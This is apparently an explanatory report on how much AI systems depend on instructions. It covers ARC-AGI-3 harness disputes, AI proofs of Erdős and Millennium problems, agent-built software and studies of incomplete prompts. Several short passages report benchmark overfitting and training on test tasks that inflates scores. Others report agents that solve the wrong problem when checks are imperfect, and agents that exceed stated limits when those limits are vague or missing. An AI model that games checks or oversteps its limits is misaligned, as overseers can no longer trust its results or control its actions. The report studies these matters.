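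The foundation had explained its reasons for a minimal interface before OpenAI complained. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that a harness can contain a great deal of its builders' intelligence, and that the benchmark should measure the intelligence of the model. According to the first of The Decoder's reports, Chollet also argued on X that if ordinary people can handle a new task without special handholding, an AGI shouldn't need it either.

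The paper's main evidence is an experiment that tested Opus 4.6 with and without a harness from a team at Duke University. The harness let the model write Python code to search the history of its own moves. It raised the score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the score was 0% either way. The paper concludes that models can perceive the games well enough through the existing interface, since Opus 4.6 nearly mastered tr87. It also concludes that specially built harnesses don't work beyond the games their builders have seen.

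The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow from this example. According to the paper, the researchers had seen only ls20, ft09 and vc33 when they built their harnesses. Both tr87 and bp35 were therefore unfamiliar, and the harness worked on one but failed on the other, which only two of 14 people solved. This is evidence that the harness helped unevenly, which is a weaker objection.

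ARC Prize tested Astra with both kinds of setup. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features a company designed for its model. For Astra, these features keep the model's reasoning and compact long records.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
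| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two in the Provider Adapter column probably mean little. The gap between the columns is far too large to attribute to variation between runs. Astra did better with its memory features and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning and no memory features. It also cost less with the memory features, because it didn't have to keep rediscovering the same rules. In games that both setups solved, runs with the Provider Adapter took less than a third of the time.

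With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This meets ARC Prize's standard of human efficiency, which counts moves. Astra cost much more than human testers, however. The Standard run at maximum effort cost about $475 per game and the 99.9% run about $340, while a human tester cost roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

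ARC Prize now reports both results and treats them as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions. It also tests how well a model chooses what to write down, since it can keep only its visible notes. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixes the two harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, still a very large increase.

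### Memory, instruction and practice

Asking where the content of each aid comes from helps to decide whether the 99.9% counts as acting without instructions. An aid is memory if its content comes from the player's own experience of the game, and instruction if someone else supplies information about how to play. The table applies this test to the aids discussed in the debate.

| Aid | Source of the content | Counts as |
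|---|---|---|
| Keeping reasoning between moves | The model's own play | Memory |
| Summarising old moves | The model's own play | Memory |
| A prompt that invites the model to carry notes forward | ARC Prize | Slight instruction, the same for every game |
| A place to write and run code | Code the model writes itself | A tool |
| Strategies for this type of game built into the harness | Engineers | Instruction |
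| Notes from another model's attempts at the game | The other model | Instruction |
| Training on imitation games | The developer | Preparation |

On this test, both features of the Provider Adapter serve as memory. Human testers could remember their thoughts from one keypress to the next, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions than the Standard harness is. OpenAI's engineers designed the memory system, but they did so for long tasks of every kind, and it doesn't contain the rules of ls20. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would become part of companies' own products, as happened when step-by-step reasoning went from a prompting technique to a built-in feature of OpenAI's o1.

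ARC Prize reasonably objects that outsiders can't read the reasoning Astra carries between moves, whereas in the Standard harness they can inspect its notes and see what it understood. This difference is a good reason to keep publishing both scores, but it isn't evidence that the hidden reasoning contains instructions.

Results achieved with tools are harder to classify. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. For the maze game tu93, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added another for combat and a third to predict the movements of patrols. No one told it to take that approach, so the result is good evidence that it can choose a method without instructions. But human testers had neither a computer to program nor a scratch pad, and ARC Prize rightly describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

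Other companies have since reported very high scores with their own harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says that Opus 5 reached that score with basic tools for searching text, running commands and handling files. If the result is accurate, Opus 5 could also do far more than its official score of 30.2% suggested. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify such scores, and it warns against treating them as progress towards AGI.

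Some of these runs clearly gave the model more than memory. On the scoreboard in Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, which covers the public games, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96% and 89% in runs that Agno labels as "seeded" by GPT-5.6. If that means Gemini started with what GPT-5.6 had learned about the games, it was in effect playing with a guide. GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 100% in runs labelled "warm", which apparently drew on earlier attempts. That would count as memory, but the model would no longer be seeing the games for the first time, as ARC Prize's human testers were.

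Practice before the test is a bigger worry than memory during it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes two kinds of overfitting, which is preparation so specific to a test that good results don't carry over to anything else. Task-specific overfitting is preparation for particular games. To show how easy this is, ARC Prize published a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games as a type, for example by training a model on thousands of imitations or giving its harness strategies that suit them.

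Private games protect well against the first kind but less well against the second. ARC Prize believes that domain-specific overfitting, whether deliberate or accidental, affected its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles of coloured grids. The puzzles represent each colour as a number. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. It must have learned which number stood for which colour from its training data.

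Something similar could have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Developers have had 25 games to imitate since March 2026, and three since the preview in July 2025. The designers tried to prevent this by making the private games unlike the public ones, and the paper describes the private games as much harder. But ARC Prize's testing policy now says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, which is difficult to reconcile with the paper. (Sol's scores fit the paper, since it got 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.)

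Astra's scores don't show how much it practised on similar games. Even if it practised a lot, its 99.9% is evidence that it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, because the private games differ from one another and none came with its solution. But a lot of practice would make the score weaker evidence that Astra could do the same in a setting its developers had never thought to imitate.

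### Fixed rules and a definite win

ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI had arrived. Its main reservation is the narrow format of ARC-AGI-3, whose games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals.

In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Astra could therefore test a rule, write it down in its shorthand and rely on it for the rest of the game. A closed-ended goal means that each level has a definite finish, which the software confirms. People who plan a holiday or run a shop have neither advantage, because customers change their minds and nothing confirms that the work is good enough.

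## Open mathematical problems and large software projects

AI systems have produced some of their most impressive results on open mathematical problems and large software projects. Nobody has found a method that solves an open mathematical problem, but its goal can still be exact, and a computer can check the answer if someone writes both the problem and the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A large software project can have a similarly clear goal and checkable result when engineers already have a working program to copy or a large set of tests. How far these results support the claim that advanced AI can solve any problem without detailed instructions depends on what people supplied besides the goal.

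A program can check a Lean proof step by step. The proof either compiles or it doesn't, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. For example, someone formalising "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" could write "two odd numbers" by mistake and get a valid proof of a trivial statement.

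### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes in mathematics but not their failures. Outsiders usually don't know how many problems a company tried, what it spent, or how much its mathematicians steered the search. The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath Erdős to fill these gaps.

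Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on his website. From the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the ones he thought hardest and most interesting, and these were written as 68 statements in Lean. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. Bloom had earlier criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, partly because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

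For each problem, the model received:

- a Lean statement to prove or disprove;
- a command line, a text editor, Lean's mathematical library, Python and a computer algebra system;
- an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022;
- a harness that let it keep notes and a to-do list, and delegate work to other agents;
- one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

Nobody suggested a method or told the models whether each statement was true. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch then ran Astra again, less systematically, with larger budgets and different harness settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five.

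| Problem | What Astra established | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number sets with distinct sums can be packed more tightly than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | A network close enough to two-colourable never needs more than three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Sums of pairs from a set of n numbers involve many different primes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
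| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is a growth rate for some forbidden pattern in a network | 1 of 3 | $617 |

There are 16 ways to choose some, all or none of the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7, and each gives a different total. The largest number in this set is 7, which improves on the 8 in the more obvious set 1, 2, 4, 8. Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 when he was 18, asks whether the largest number in a set of n numbers with this property must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that the answer is no, because with enough numbers the largest can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes.

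Here Astra had to work out which answer was correct as well as find a method, and on problems 1 and 74 the answer was the opposite of what Erdős had suspected. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the proof for problem 548 is surprisingly short and elegant, and Astra's four proofs for problem 126 seem to contain three distinct arguments. They are more cautious about originality, because a solution to an open problem often recombines known techniques, and experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a small adjustment that everyone had missed.

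However, someone who picked one of the 68 problems at random had only about a 3% chance of getting a solution for $300. Trying again helped with a few problems but not with most. Epoch's 172 completed attempts at 56 of the others all failed.

The effective budget was also higher than the stated one. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 at Astra's real prices. Epoch corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the real prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs about $10,000 on average at the official limit, including failed attempts. Epoch spent more than $220,000 on all attempts, which solved five problems, an average of more than $44,000 per solved problem.

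The score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument and then run out of budget before finishing the Lean version. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme example of how long a Lean version can be. An OpenAI model had earlier settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page proof, which took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

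Astra did far better on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a separate set of very hard problems with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6%, against 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. The Lean requirement and the budget explain part of the gap between 97.6% and 3%. But a problem with a known answer can also be solved with existing methods, whereas an open problem may need a new idea.

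The 3% figure no longer reflects what AI can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which used a stronger, unreleased model.

### Gaps between primes

Some results improve on an earlier answer without settling the underlying question. Mathematicians suspect, but have not proved, that infinitely many pairs of primes are only 2 apart, such as 11 and 13. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240, and OpenAI then announced a proof that lowers it to 186.

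The drop from 240 to 186 is much bigger than the previous improvement, though 186 is still far from 2. OpenAI also announced an improvement to a result about unusually large gaps, in a term that had stood for more than 80 years. It published the proofs along with abridged versions of Astra's reasoning. OpenAI says Astra "helped establish" the bound of 186, which leaves open how much of the argument came from people. The result is good evidence of what researchers can achieve with Astra, but weaker evidence of what Astra would do with the problem on its own.

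### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI has given a fuller account of its best-known mathematical claim, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model more capable than Astra had proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force.

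OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what its staff did:

1. On 1 September they heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, and decided to try their new model on all the open ones and a few others.
2. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others tried to prove that they don't.
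3. They also set easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours.
4. They judged from this that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

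The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

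So "without being told how" is only partly right. The Euler solution and the pooled insights came from the agents' own work, so, like the notes Astra kept in ARC-AGI-3, they resemble memory more than instruction. But people chose which problem deserved the resources, set a useful intermediate goal and decided when the groups should share what they knew, much as a good head of a research laboratory does. OpenAI's account gives no reason to think that a single agent would have succeeded with only the problem statement.

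The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The two mathematicians had found a way to build solutions that reach infinite speed by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers. The outside force in their solutions was not smooth enough for the prize problem, so the AI had to overcome that obstacle. The most important part of the method was therefore already in print, though this doesn't make the proof less real, since human mathematicians also build on published methods.

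Another possible source of help is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's models, and the rumours turned out to be about them. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw any of it before publication, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

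### A checked theorem and an unconfirmed paper

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof as both a Lean program and an ordinary mathematical paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions and found that they differ.

They first show with a simple example how this can happen. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x + 1)(x − 1)². They gave ChatGPT a "proof" of this with the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Anyone who looked only at the successful check could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

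In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma (an intermediate result) limits the size of a certain function and its derivatives. The written version needs four more derivatives of the input than of the output, and the closest Lean version needs five, so Lean confirms a weaker result than the paper states. A later estimate about pressure also differs between the two versions, in both its formula and its argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the written proof is right, though they don't claim the written proof is wrong.

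They also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Mathematicians can still compare a particular paper with a particular program, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that, about two months after the announcement, Hansen thought the Lean code did contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has strong formal support, but the paper people would read to understand it still needs ordinary review.

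The popular claim that advanced AI can solve any problem only requires AI to establish whether a mathematical statement is true, not to explain why. Mathematicians usually want the explanation too, and Lean doesn't check whether a proof provides one.

A second Millennium problem shows the same division. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe most of the fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This result would cover half of the official problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists confirmed on 10 November that the Lean statement matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released.

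### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. These are better evidence for the popular claim in one respect, because OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports. Apparently nobody pooled insights along the way. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing use at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

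In October, OpenAI said that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of them. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's 3% on the Erdős set, because OpenAI chose the problems and some families contain partial progress. OpenAI had disclosed less in August, when it published ten results from an early version of Astra. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described them as "a selection", and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reported that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems but that the company didn't disclose how many.

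OpenAI also released only the manuscripts it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many, but not all, have Lean proofs, and OpenAI accepts that some of the others may contain errors. Two of the most prominent results, one on the Riemann zeta function and one on a case of the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the standard procedure. Engadget says that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times says that the group had not endorsed them. The second account fits better with OpenAI's description, which mentions only advice on how to publish.

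The claim about single prompts is harder to check because OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat it as unverified until others can repeat the results. That seems right, since a Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true but not whether the prompt was one sentence or five pages of hints.

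The table compares what people supplied in the three cases with the best records.

| | Erdős set | Navier–Stokes | October manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Bloom, before any run | OpenAI, prompted by rumours | OpenAI, about 4,000 problems |
| Hints | None during a run | Problem versions, the Euler solution, pooled insights | Unknown, because the prompts are unpublished |
| Attempts | One per problem in the official run | About 10,000 agents in the successful group | Nearly always one agent per paper, according to OpenAI |
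| Selection of results | None, as Epoch reported every failure | OpenAI announced its successes on Euler and Navier–Stokes | OpenAI chose what was significant enough |
| Check | Lean proof of a fixed statement | Lean proof that differs from the paper | Lean proofs for many results |

The Erdős set has the least impressive numbers, but it is the best evidence of independent work because people settled everything in advance and then did not intervene.

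Willison (2026) quotes a prompt from a project in which Anthropic spent $100,000 having Claude look for weaknesses in cryptography. The prompt states that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit" and requests hard findings. This instruction sets a standard for success without specifying a method. But it begins with "again", so someone had apparently had to repeat it.

People sometimes supply the approach too. On 20 November, Alpöge posted a note claiming that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude supplied key steps that he could not yet fully explain. The newspaper's reports conflict on how far outsiders have checked the proof. *With AI, scientists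 may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, while *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists had certified the proof. Even if the proof is correct, it is a joint achievement, and the human contribution was the choice of method.

### An old program as a specification

Programmers seldom specify a large program as precisely as a Lean statement, but an existing version of the program can serve as the specification. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, had it ported from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer, running about 50 AI workflows, ported 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could write or even read carefully.

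The request "rewrite this in Rust" is only four words, but the old program's code determines thousands of details that those words leave open. In an invented example, one of its functions splits text at commas. Given "red,,blue", it could return two pieces, or three with an empty one in the middle. The instruction "split the text at commas" doesn't specify which. The Zig code does, and a test may as well.

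So the AI had an unusually detailed goal, context and check for the port. The new program should behave like the old one, the AI could read the old source code, and tests could compare the results. The old code also provided much of the method, because a translator can keep its structure and algorithms. But code often can't be carried over line by line, because Zig leaves the programmer to manage memory by hand, while Rust enforces strict rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory and when. Finding a Rust design that keeps the same behaviour is real problem solving, though the AI didn't have to decide what a JavaScript toolkit should do.

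Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. If none of Bun's tests had a line ending in a comma, a new version could drop the empty field after the comma, pass every test and still break a customer's data. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the old and new programs on the same fresh inputs and comparing the outputs, but only if there is an old program to run.

### A C compiler built by sixteen agents

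In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust over about two weeks. A compiler turns a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can run, and C is a widely used language with a detailed public standard. The agents worked without internet access through nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could build Linux, the operating system kernel used on most of the world's servers.

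Carlini didn't tell the agents how to design the compiler, and each agent chose its own next task. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the harness. He warned that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

Late in the project, the agents often broke working features when they added new ones, so Carlini introduced stricter automatic checks on every change. With hundreds of small tests, each agent could work on a different failure, but building Linux is one enormous test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work.

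To solve this, Carlini wrote a new harness that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve one of the files Claude's compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs. Carlini didn't tell the agents how to fix the bugs, but he split one check that was too coarse to guide them into many smaller ones. This is close to what Simon meant by structuring a problem before a solver starts. GCC also served as a specification, since it compiled every file in Linux correctly.

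The finished compiler passed about 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried. However, it relied on GCC for a small part of the code needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own tools for the last stages of building a program were unreliable. The programs it produced also ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimizations turned off. Anyone buying a compiler would want fast programs, but a test that checks only for correct output gives an agent no reason to make them fast.

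### Tests with unstated requirements

Carlini's agents could run their tests and learn from the failures. When a solver can't see the tests, it may fail them by missing a requirement nobody stated. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 programming tasks, uses hidden tests. A model receives the code of a real software project and a description of a problem in it, and the hidden tests are used to check its fix. Those tests come from the fix that the project's own programmers made.

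In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In one task, the hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that gives the function a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

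The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that models often failed. Even if every other task were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. Flawed tests can also make models look better than they are. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks, and a model that has memorized the original fix can supply a function name that can't be deduced from the description. Its pass would then look like skill at working from a brief description, even though its training had supplied the missing instruction.

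## What happens when instructions are shortened or left incomplete

Several research teams have tested how much AI systems depend on detailed instructions by giving them the same task with full and with shortened instructions. This is the cleanest way to test that dependence because only the instructions change. The omissions were deliberate, unlike the accidental ones in the flawed SWE-bench tasks. Systems usually did worse with shortened instructions, but how much worse depended heavily on what was missing.

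### Professional work with a shorter brief

In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on paid work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and an average task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabeled work by the AI and a professional. On a subset of 220 tasks, they judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.1, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

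These tasks came with full instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues list this as a limitation, because working out what a task involves often takes effort in real life. But the expert graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. This suggests that professionals often get fairly detailed instructions too.

The team then cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions no longer specified where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with them, and had the most trouble working out the context. The files were still attached, so it could have found much of the missing information there. The team didn't give professionals the shortened prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have coped better.

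Extra instructions also helped. GPT-5 often lost to the professionals because of obvious formatting errors, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs. The researchers wrote a general prompt instructing it to convert its documents to images, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and fix any problems. The black squares disappeared, serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. An experienced consultant would rarely need to be told to check slides before sending them. GPT-5 could already inspect its own work, but it did so only 15% of the time without the prompt, compared with 97% with it.

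### Removing the goal, the context or the limits

The shortened GDPval prompts left out several kinds of information at once. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these in *AM-Bench* by writing seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, either the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent could do were ambiguous or missing.

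In one task, the full request asked for an exact count of the lines in a file. The version with an ambiguous goal asked for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal named the file without specifying what to produce. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses, with three attempts at every combination, for a total of 20,160 runs.

| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered the agents' questions (estimate) |
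|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| A clear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Clear limits | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Any stated limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, the success rate fell from 76.5% to 12.5%, but even a perfect agent would have failed many of these runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted still failed the task. The 12.5% mostly measures how often agents could guess the intended result from the remaining clues.

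Missing context is a better test of resourcefulness, because the tasks gave agents tools for exploring their surroundings. The agents did search, and when the context was ambiguous or missing, they used 62% more text on average than with full instructions, but they still succeeded less than a third of the time.

A model's results with full instructions were also a poor predictor of its results without them. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with complete instructions but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on average across the six incomplete versions. Sol succeeded in 17.0% of those runs, compared with 24.8% for the leader, DeepSeek V4 Flash. An employer who chose a model by its score on well-specified tasks could therefore end up with one that handles vague requests less well than the alternatives.

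For the last column, whenever an agent asked a question, the researchers replaced that run's result with the average for the same model and harness on the full instructions. This assumes that any question, however poor, would have led the user to supply everything missing, so the estimates are probably too high. They are still far below 76.5%, mainly because agents seldom asked. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in only about 10% in the other three, so how often an agent asks depends a good deal on the software around the model.

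### One request with two sensible readings

Suppose a manager writes to an AI assistant in mid-October, "Send Dana the sales figures for last quarter." By the calendar, last quarter was July to September. But if the company's financial year ends on 31 January, the last complete financial quarter was May to July. Both readings are sensible, and the two sets of figures could lead Dana to different conclusions.

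The assistant can fail in three ways:

- **It doesn't notice the gap.** It sends the figures for July to September without considering that the company might count its quarters differently.
- **It guesses wrongly.** It notices both readings, picks the calendar quarter, and is mistaken.
- **It asks too much.** It asks which quarter the manager means, but also which currency to use, whether Dana would like a chart, and how to sign the email.

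Dana receives the same wrong figures in the first two cases, so a benchmark that checks only the final result can't distinguish them. The two cases need different remedies, though. Better information about the company would help an assistant that guessed badly, but one that didn't notice the gap would not have looked for that information.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the chance and the cost of a mistake. If p is the chance that the best guess is right, L is the cost of a wrong guess, and q is the cost of interrupting someone, then asking is worthwhile when:

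(1 − p) × L > q

Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the manager means the calendar quarter, a mistake would take 30 minutes to fix, and a question would take two minutes of the manager's time. Guessing would then lose 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If the manager only wants a rough idea and a correction would take two minutes, guessing would lose 0.6 minutes on average, and a question would be a nuisance. The company's last quarterly report might also show which quarter is meant, so that the assistant needn't guess or ask. An assistant that doesn't notice the second reading behaves as if it were certain, so it never asks, however long a mistake would take to fix.

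### Tests of whether agents ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on programming tasks. They had GPT-4o shorten each of the 500 task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified so that a programmer could understand the general problem but not solve it. One shortened description mentioned only that "a method" failed on a certain kind of input. A second AI model played the user and had the full description, so an agent that asked which method failed would learn that it was `Header.fromstring`.

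When required to ask questions, every model solved more of the shortened tasks than it did without asking, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest, reached 89% of the performance it had with full instructions. The models hardly ever asked unless required to.

The researchers also mixed full and shortened descriptions to test whether agents could tell when they needed to ask a question. They told the agents either that they could ask if something was unclear or that success depended on asking.

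| Model | Didn't ask about a vague task: mild prompt | Didn't ask: strong prompt | Asked about a complete task: mild prompt | Asked: strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the strong prompt, Llama asked about nearly everything, so its questions didn't indicate whether it had noticed a gap. Qwen never asked, although it was one of the best programmers in the group. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds when the prompt became stronger. The test counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, which may have been unfair to agents that looked around before asking.

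Exploring the code before asking questions worked well. The Claude Sonnet models usually did this, then asked about what they couldn't find, such as what behaviour the user expected. DeepSeek and Qwen asked straight away, and some of their questions were about details that were in the code. Qwen asked around six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 around four, but both got roughly the same amount of information.

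Some models did fairly well on the shortened descriptions without asking for the missing details. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that data leakage may be one reason. OpenAI's audit found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that Qwen filled gaps with confident assumptions that turned out to be right.

Later results show that models still differ a lot in how much they gain from asking questions. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from longer tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning the user. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 69% of the incomplete tasks at least once in three attempts without the tool and 91% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% without the tool and did no better with it. Models that asked selectively tended to get more from each question.

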